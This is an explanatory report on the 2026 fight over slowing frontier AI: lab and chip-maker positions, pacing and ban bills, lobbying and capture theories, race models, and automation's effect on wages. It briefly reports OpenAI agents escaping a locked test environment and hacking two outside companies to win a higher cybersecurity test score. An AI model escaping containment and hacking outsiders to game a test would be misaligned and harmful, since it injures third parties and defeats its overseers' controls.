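# AI industry lobbying against a slowdown, and how the gains from AI are divided

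## What the proposals to slow AI ask for, and who supports and opposes them

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. The main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In 2026 leading figures at four of them supported slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and neither did Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips. Both sides have taken their case to Washington. The dispute is about money as well as safety, because a rule on how fast AI may improve would help some firms and hurt others, and AI itself may move income from workers to owners of capital.

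Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which the most advanced AI improves, without stopping it. A pause halts the training or release of AI above some level of capability, for a time or until certain conditions hold. Several people who now campaign for pacing reject a pause.

### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

Calls for a slowdown predate the labs' support for one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter, signed by Musk among others, calling for a halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. *What's Happening Now* reports that the letter brought "essentially no change in the pace of frontier development".

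Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now the best-known advocate of pacing, thinks the idea "made little sense back then". Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody could have used the extra time. He says the models of 2023 could not deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree, so working on their alignment (making a model behave as people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A signatory of the letter could reply that the time might have gone into building the institutions that Amodei's plan now urgently needs, since that work did not have to wait for better models.

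Two things changed the labs' public position. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a global mechanism for pausing. Fortune (2026) reported a major condition, that several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop together on the same terms. Anthropic offered missile treaties as a loose model but gave few specifics. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down".

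The other was an accident, which OpenAI revealed on 21 July. Some of its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, all to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

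### The proposals, from the mildest to the strictest

A week later, on 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the option to slow down later and were not asking anyone to do so yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their reason was that a lab that slows alone loses ground to its competitors, so each keeps going even if all of them would prefer a slower pace.

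Some company leaders supported the statement along with staff. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, though OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" in its endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

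Amodei published a three-step plan on September 12. In the first step, each frontier lab would admit "embedded evaluators", an outside team with the same access as an employee, including an office badge and a company laptop. The team would check that the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the lab trains them. Bank supervisors already work in roughly the same way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and OpenAI has also committed to it.

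In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult, so Amodei wants government support. In the third step, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China, that includes some way to verify compliance. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training.

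The detail came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
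3. Embedded evaluators become compulsory.
4. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it must wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The wait in the fourth principle is the most novel of these. It would be "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", according to the essay as quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. The company announced other steps alongside it, which Parekh (2026) lists in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. They include a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training its next model and a pause in the general release of new frontier models until its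 filters against misuse improve. Amodei describes these as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The legal waiting period would slow AI progress less than one might guess, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They also use the AI Futures Project's model, so the two results are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. In September Amodei had said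 that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the waiting period alone would fall far short of that, and most of the delay would have to come from the fifth principle, whose thresholds no one has yet set.

Some critics want AI development to stop rather than slow down. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that slowing down would not solve the problem, comparing the labs to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

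Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants to put it into law. On 3 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would separately pause all "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had its rules in place. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individuals who break the law would face up to 20 years in prison and companies would face "the corporate death penalty".

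Sanders and Casar's bill defines "superintelligence" more broadly than most writers, who use the word for AI far beyond human ability. The bill's definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The permanent ban might therefore reach models that companies already sell or soon will.

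### Three kinds of slowing, and whose income they touch

People on both sides conflate three policies that could be adopted separately: slowing the training of frontier models, regulating their safety, and slowing the adoption of AI in workplaces. Amodei's first three principles are mainly safety regulation. A company could satisfy all three and still improve its models as fast as it liked, apart from the cost of compliance and the chance that the government blocks something. The last two principles are about speed. None of the five would stop an insurer from replacing claims handlers with a model already on the market. Amodei told a conference in September that even under a complete freeze, companies would be using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value the technology could already provide. If so, adoption could continue for years even if frontier models stopped improving.

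Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also introduced a bill to temporarily ban new AI data centres. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that one aim is to ensure the AI boom "benefits workers instead of harming them". Data centres are used both to train models and to serve customers, so the ban would limit both the development of frontier models and the everyday use of AI.

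The difference matters for who gains and loses. Labour income is the wages, salaries and benefits people get for working. Capital income is what they get for owning things, including profits, dividends, interest, rent and gains on shares. An AI engineer paid partly in shares has labour income when they receive the shares, and capital income if the shares rise. Wealth is what a person owns minus what they owe at a given moment, whereas income is measured over a period such as a month or a year. Workplace adoption directly affects labour income. News about frontier AI can change wealth overnight, before wages change, because share prices reflect the profits that investors expect. Axios put shares tied to AI at about 40% of the stock market and about a third of American wealth.

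### Who stands where

Amodei's September essay led other executives to take sides quickly. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk endorsed it within about an hour, Altman by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind by evening. The table draws mostly on a survey of positions by Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, and on later statements. The entry for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz shows its general stance on regulation, taken from Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), *The Little Tech Agenda*, which predates the pacing proposals.

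| Who | Coordinated slowdown? | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Amodei) | For | Wants a law under which government can stop a training run; rejects a pause |
| OpenAI (Altman) | For | Wants mandatory national safety rules; says pacing is worth its cost |
| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | For, details open | Proposes a standards body, probably funded by industry |
| SpaceXAI (Musk) | For | "Dario is right"; wants rivals to test each other's models |
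| Microsoft (Satya Nadella) | For pacing, with a reservation | Opposes control by "a handful of entities" |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | Against | Each lab should set its own pace |
| Nvidia (Huang) | Against | Sees no need for new laws |
| Andreessen Horowitz | General stance only | Calls bad government policy the top threat to start-ups |
| David Sacks, former Trump official | Against waiting for government | Dares the labs to slow down by themselves |

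AI companies rarely share a single position on these proposals, and there are disagreements even within the "for" rows. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one proposing shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as safeguards proved effective. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that they named no enforcer, while Amodei wants Congress to create one. The labs also disagree about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic was missing from a July letter supporting such models, although the company says it has never sought a ban. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement two months before Meta's chief executive rejected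 "some kind of industrywide coordination", though the two positions are strictly compatible because the signatories asked only for tools.

### The opponents' reasons

The most influential objection in Washington is about competition with China. If American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, the world gets the same dangerous systems slightly later, from developers beyond the reach of American evaluators and courts, and the United States loses its lead. Sacks has pressed this argument, and Amodei accepts much of it. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much time as their lead over China allows. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, which is less than the "year or two" sought in the September essay. Making up the difference would require either an agreement with China or a longer lead. Amodei is working on both, and Mowshowitz (2026),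 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes the request for three bills to tighten controls on technology exports. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, has opposed tighter controls all year.

Zuckerberg argues that labs already have incentives to make their models safe. A lab that ships badly aligned models will lose customers, he says, because people will not use agents that ignore their wishes, and it will face "significant liability" if its models do harm. He also argues that a lab knows its own systems better than any regulator does. He gives the example of Meta, which held back its Muse agent for several months because of safety and security concerns, without first asking its competitors to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Huang similarly argues that a company with an unsafe product should stop and fix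 it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

This argument is good for ordinary product faults but weaker for the accidents that set off the debate. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July had not chosen to use those agents, so customer demand could not have protected them. Liability does cover outsiders, but a company can pay damages only up to what it is worth, and nobody can collect after a large enough catastrophe. Amodei wants regulation added to existing liability, with no legal shield for companies that comply. In the same essay, he opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, and would leave states free to go further in most areas.

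A third group objects to who would hold the power. The programmer Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, observed that the leading lab was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while restricting others. Howard would rather not slow down at all, but his alternative is to let everyone except the leader use the top model for such research, so that the frontier stays where it is while the others catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but has a similar worry. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed limiting the pace of AI development, and Karpf does not think a competitor should set the rules. Limiting the law to frontier companies spares start-ups the paperwork but does not address either objection.

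Some critics question the labs' motives. Huang has suggested that the alarm over AI hacking doubles as a sales pitch, according to Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. Sacks wrote that if the labs did not slow down voluntarily, their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", that is, an attempt to make the rules serve the firms they govern. The labs' critics can face similar charges. Parekh points out that a cap on computing power, one of two methods Amodei floated in September, would have directly reduced demand for the chips Huang sells. Amodei now prefers capability thresholds. Having a stake in the outcome does not make either side wrong about China or rogue agents.

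### How companies press their case

Firms try to shape these rules through direct lobbying, trade groups, election spending and personal access to officials. In direct lobbying, a company's employees or hired professionals contact officials to change what government does; US law requires them to disclose only part of this. Trade groups lobby for many firms at once, which spreads the cost and lets members back positions they would rather not defend publicly. Companies and their owners can also spend on elections, often through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Access, which means being able to get officials on the phone, leaves the fewest records. Altman discussed the need for pacing with White House officials before OpenAI endorsed the July statement. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman 2026) reports that Huang told senators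 on 3 December that President Trump had telephoned twice during Huang's brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive. Explaining in 2024 why they backed Trump, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz complained at some length that President Biden would not meet them, though they had by then met his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, found that complaint more telling than anything they said about technology policy.

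## Economic theories of why a company would fight or support a slowdown

Economists mostly treat lobbying as an investment that a firm makes when it expects to gain more than it spends. This easily explains why a chip maker would oppose a slowdown, but it is harder to explain why a company would ask the government to restrain it. The company may expect the rule to hurt its competitors more, or it may want to escape a race that is bad for everyone in it. Its leaders may also believe what they say about the danger, which is the motive economic theory is least able to explain.

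### Who organises, and what they ask for

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that because individuals weigh their own gains and losses, small groups with a lot at stake per member tend to beat large groups with little at stake per member. Suppose a law would benefit a million people by $10 each and cost one firm $5 million. The public has twice as much at stake in total, but few people would campaign for a week to gain $10, especially since they would get it without campaigning if the law passed. The firm has enough at stake to hire lobbyists.

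For AI, Olson's theory predicts that labs, chip makers and investors will dominate the debate while the public barely takes part. That is only partly right, since AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres were campaigning for a slowdown before the labs' leaders were, as Axios points out. The theory predicts who will take part but not what they will want, and this dispute has concentrated interests on both sides. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists teachers, lawyers, health care and finance among the established groups whose income AI threatens, and any of them could join the dispute by pressing an AI regulator to protect that income.

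George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his claim that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves it. Stigler thought firms wanted four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, control over substitutes and complements, and help in fixing prices. AI policy could provide the last three. A licence for frontier models would be a barrier to entry, and restrictions on open-weight models would weaken a cheap substitute for the labs' paid services. An antitrust exemption for pacing AI development might let competitors agree on matters other than safety, such as prices.

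Nvidia gains when AI models are cheap and plentiful, because its chips are a complement to them. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind July's letter supporting open-weight models.

Stigler's theory works best when the firms in an industry want the same thing, and AI firms do not. Still, *Law Proofing the Future* identifies three conditions that make capture more likely (fast-changing technology, firms that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources), and frontier AI meets all of them. A regulator that gets its information and staff from the labs may come to share their views even if nobody takes a bribe.

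### What a government trades off

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put the politician into the model. Their article "Protection for Sale" (1994) is about tariffs, but the reasoning applies to any policy. Each organised lobby tells the government how much it will contribute for each possible policy *p*. The government then picks the policy that maximises

G(p) = C₁(p) + C₂(p) + … + a × W(p)

Each C is one lobby's contribution, W is the welfare of the whole public (lobbies included), and *a* is the weight officials put on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If *a* is zero, officials choose the policy that brings them the most in total contributions.

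Suppose a safety rule would benefit the public by $10 billion and cost one firm $4 billion, for a net gain of $6 billion, and that the firm is the only lobby. If officials value each dollar of welfare at *a* dollars, the firm must pay *a* × $6 billion to block the rule. With *a* at 0.1, that is $600 million, far less than the $4 billion the firm would lose. The price depends on how much officials value the welfare they give up, while the firm's own stake only sets the most it will pay. If *a* is above two thirds, the price exceeds $4 billion and the rule passes.

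Organised lobbies on opposite sides partly cancel each other out. A split AI industry should therefore leave Congress freer than a united one would.

The model has been hard to reconcile with data. When Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted it to American trade barriers in 1999, they estimated that officials gave many times more weight to welfare than to contributions. Either contributions barely sway officials, or influence works mostly in some other way, perhaps through persuasion. Grossman and Helpman assume that officials know what each policy would do, but the dispute over the pace of AI development is largely about how each policy would affect welfare. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes AI companies tying rivalry with China to requests for lighter regulation, until "regulatory leniency becomes the only patriotic option". A company that convinces officials of this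 has changed their view of which policies improve welfare and does not need to contribute anything.

### Raising rivals' costs, and respectable allies

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a testing requirement costs the leading lab $1 per unit of service and its competitors $3, and the market price rises by $2. The leader earns $1 more on every unit it sells. Compliance often costs large firms less per unit because much of the cost is fixed and they can spread it over more customers.

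The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* applies the idea to Amodei's proposals, comparing them to an approval process that drug companies design to be so expensive that no generic drug could enter the market. Open-weight models are AI's closest equivalent to generics, and a government power to block releases might affect them most, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The theory fits the proposed waiting period less well, because a lab that relies heavily on its newest model for research would lose more from the wait than a competitor that relies less on its own.

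Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) describes how businesses that profit from a regulation can find allies who support it for moral reasons. Baptists in the American South publicly argued for a ban on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the ban closed their legal competitors one day a week. Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers.

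Supporters of deregulation have the same kind of alliance. People who sincerely fear China's government make the moral case, and companies that want fewer rules or more chip sales benefit from it. Because both sides have such bootleggers, finding one does not show which side is right.

### A race that leaves both labs worse off

These theories are about firms that gain at someone else's expense. A lab might also want a rule because it is stuck. Suppose two labs must each choose to race or to pace, with these payoffs (Lab A's comes first):

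| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **Lab A races** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. A does better by racing in either case, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 5, even though both would get 8 if they slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down does not solve it, because each lab does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does.

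An enforceable rule solves this problem. Racing is always worth 2 more than pacing, so any penalty above 2 makes pacing the better choice. Both labs would accept that penalty, and neither would expect to incur it. They can support the rule even if they don't care about humanity and have no plan to hurt a smaller competitor.

The model can also include a chip supplier that earns 2 from each racing lab and 1 from each pacing lab. It makes 4 in a race and 2 under the rule, so it opposes the rule. The labs together gain 6 from the rule and could compensate the supplier for its loss, but they face Olson's collective action problem. Each lab gains 3 whether or not it helps pass the rule, so neither would alone fund a campaign that costs 4. The supplier has no other firm to leave the lobbying to, so it will spend up to 2 to fight the rule.

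The public is part of the real dispute but has no payoff in this game. The labs might prefer 8 to 5 because pacing averts disasters, or because it lets them act as a cartel, spending less on research and charging more for old models. The payoffs in the table would be the same in either case.

The other is time, because if the labs face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other did, each can threaten to race forever once the other cheats. A lab that cheats then earns 10 in that round and 5 in every later one, while each lab earns 8 every round if both keep pacing. Pacing holds without government involvement as long as each lab values the next round at least 40% as much as the current one. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, that threshold rises to about 63%.

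### What the formal models of racing add

Most formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to another team that succeeds. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

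Suppose *n* teams are racing to build AI, *e* is the enmity between them, and μ is how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety in deciding who wins. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, the chance is zero. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero. With five teams, the risk is 60%, and halving their enmity cuts it to 20%.

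Surprisingly, more information increases the risk. For the same two teams, the risk rises from zero to 33% if each learns its own capability. It rises to 42% if each also learns the other's, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because their firms can respond to each other over time. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Once the leader gets ahead of safety, a disaster can end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What happens then depends on the danger:

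- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting joint pacing cannot hold.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing all the time is no longer stable and pacing is.

With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. Pacing is harder to sustain in this range if firms can hide their best models for a while before deploying them, because a cheater can build a lead before anyone reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's result is a reason to let labs see whether their rivals are cheating, while Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason not to let them see how close those rivals are. An embedded evaluator could do both by reporting on compliance and keeping the capability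 scores private.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the incentive to race into parts. Three labs pass through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A delay gives safety research time to build up. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month cuts the cumulative hazard by at least

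Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how impatient they are), κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. In Gan's baseline this comes to about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points and the danger that each lab's speed imposes on the others for 0.5. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the market. A rule binding every lab would accept the delay for a cut of just 0.25%.

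In that baseline, racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the best common rule takes 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. If one lab adopts the rule's pace alone, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and risk falls by 27% as much as it would if every lab followed the rule. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and should not be used as forecasts. Under the best common rule, labs spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is much closer to a pause than to anything Amodei has proposed.

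In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Defenders of open models would probably welcome this result, but real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign competitors, which the model omits.

Much of the disagreement among these models comes from different assumptions about how bad it is to come second. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals who regard second place as an infinite loss remove safeguards, even though they should wait according to ordinary investment theory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the loser of a safe race keeps part of the value, and self-interest can then lead countries to a moratorium.

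Experimental evidence is also limited. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two "companies" choose safe or unsafe development for about nine rounds on average. The unsafe choice always has the higher payoff in the current round but adds to a company's own risk of losing everything. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did, and those who fell behind took more risks. That result came from exploratory analysis. The experiment also leaves out the harm to others that makes AI races worrying, because the risk fell only on the player who took it.

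### The value of a small change in the odds

If a rule would cost a firm $20 billion, cutting its chance of passing by one percentage point, say from 30% to 29%, is worth $200 million to the firm on average (0.01 × $20 billion). A $10 million campaign pays for itself if it lowers the chance by 0.05 percentage points.

By this arithmetic, companies should spend heavily on politics, but Gordon Tullock noticed in 1972 that they did not. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) argues that most campaign giving behaves more like ordinary consumption, which rises with income, than like a purchase of policy. As a share of the economy, it had not grown appreciably in a century. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. After accounting for fixed differences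 among legislators and their constituents, they found little relationship between money and votes, which led them to ask why interest groups give at all.

Another answer is that influence is cheap. *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (Ansolabehere, 2013) describes two extremes from Grossman and Helpman's later work. If many politicians compete for one firm's support, the firm can get a great deal for very little. Under other assumptions, politicians collect large sums and do nothing. Free riding also holds spending down, since a firm that shares a benefit with its competitors would like them to pay for it. Some forms of influence, such as a phone call from a chief executive or a job offer to a former official, aren't recorded as political spending. A firm also rarely knows how much its money will change the odds of getting the policy it wants, or even whether it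 will improve them, because heavy spending can provoke a backlash.

These answers have very different implications for AI companies. If influence is cheap, a company can buy a lot of it with a small budget, but if money does little, it may waste a huge one. The amount a company spends on politics is decent evidence of how much it cares about a rule, but poor evidence of whether it is getting its way.

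### Are the labs seeking capture?

David Sacks has made the charge of regulatory capture longest. In October 2025, while still the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026 he complained that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need federal approval to release models or sell chips, though he allowed that the motive might be ideological (MRC Free Speech America (2026)).

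Sacks dared the labs in September to slow down, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But he objected that in return they wanted a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would override product liability. Sacks is also an interested party, a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

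In Karpf's version of the capture argument, Amodei believes the warnings but has produced "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", such as making competitors adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf expects the embedded evaluators to be captured too, because they will either be paid lab salaries by people invested in the lab, or earn far less and soon apply for jobs there. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Karpf would respond to capture with more government enforcement, whereas Sacks would respond with less regulation.

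Amodei replies that the content of a rule matters more than who supports it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules Anthropic has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory testing only for models above a computing-power threshold, with protections against political favouritism in decisions to block them.

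Capture and sincere concern do predict different behaviour, at least in places:

| What to look at | If the aim is capture | If the concern is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Mostly start-ups and open-weight developers | Whoever has the most dangerous models, including the lab itself |
| What the lab does without a law | Nothing that costs it much | Some costly restraint, though less than a law would require |
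| Who checks compliance | Evaluators who depend on the labs | Evaluators the labs cannot pay or dismiss |
| Private advice on bills | Weaker than the public position | The same as the public position |
| Support if the rule stops helping the lab | Fades | Continues |

The exemptions spare start-ups the costs but do nothing for the leader's closest competitors. Bradley Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. The effect depends on the slowdown's design. Amodei's plan contains both a waiting period after every new model, which slows all frontier labs alike and roughly preserves their order, and a fixed capability threshold, which stops the leader first and lets the others catch up.

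A lab with real but moderate concern would refuse Sacks's dare to slow down voluntarily and still support a law. In the game above, a lab that paces while its rival races gets 3 instead of 5, so it will do so only if it values the benefit to everyone else at more than 2. A lab's voluntary steps do show roughly how much it is willing to give up. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a modest sacrifice, and Karpf notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

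The timing is some evidence that Anthropic's support for regulation is sincere. Amodei was already calling for regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023, when Anthropic had no lead to protect. In 2025 Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's transparency law, SB 53, according to The Decoder. A company seeking a long-term strategic advantage might have done the same, but the benefit would have been distant and uncertain.

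The choice of evaluators is some evidence for the opposite conclusion. Anthropic has suggested METR, a research group that tests AI models, and critics cited by Olson list financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Having the government appoint and pay the evaluators would remove much of that objection, and if a lab resisted this, its resistance would support Karpf's argument.

A company can sincerely believe in a slowdown and also profit from it. The investor Gavin Baker called Amodei "surely sincere" in Olson's paraphrase, and added that the rules would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. Support from a lab that is behind is also weak evidence of sincerity, since that lab gains when the leader has to wait. The strongest evidence would be a lab lobbying, in private as well as in public, for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors.

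## Economic theories of how AI divides income between workers and owners

A technology can make a country richer and still leave many of its workers poorer, because the owners of the technology may gain more than the country as a whole does. David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but two years later he had come to accept that it could, and wrote that his views "had undergone a considerable change", as Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills*. Many economists now study the question with models that break work into tasks.

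### Tasks, machines and the wage bill

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) set out a leading theory in *Automation and New Tasks*. Making a shirt, for example, involves tasks such as design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. Only people can do some of these tasks. For the rest, a firm can use either people or capital (software as well as machines), and it picks whichever costs less. Automation means capital becomes able to do a task that used to require a person.

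Automation affects pay in two opposite ways. Workers lose the automated task, which always lowers labour's share of the industry's income (the displacement effect). But the firm now does the task more cheaply, so it produces more and needs more people for the tasks that capital can't do (the productivity effect). Technology also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which raise both labour's share and the demand for workers.

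Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share. Suppose output is 100 and labour's share is 60%, so wages are 60 and capital income is 40. If AI cuts labour's share to 50% and output doesn't change, wages fall to 50. Output would have to rise by 20% to bring wages back to 60. If output rises by 50%, wages rise to 75, but capital income also rises to 75.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also derives this relation, with the percentage change in the wage equal to the percentage rise in output per worker minus the percentage fall in labour's share. In its main case, AI raises wages, but a larger share of income goes to capital. If AI can replace workers perfectly, wages fall.

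Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation is worst for workers when the machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. They call these machines "so-so technologies". Suppose a company pays a person $10 to handle a phone call and a chatbot can do it for $9. Workers lose $10 in wages and the company saves only $1. If the chatbot costs $1, workers lose the same $10, but the company saves $9 per call, which it can use to lower prices or expand, and some of that money will employ people elsewhere.

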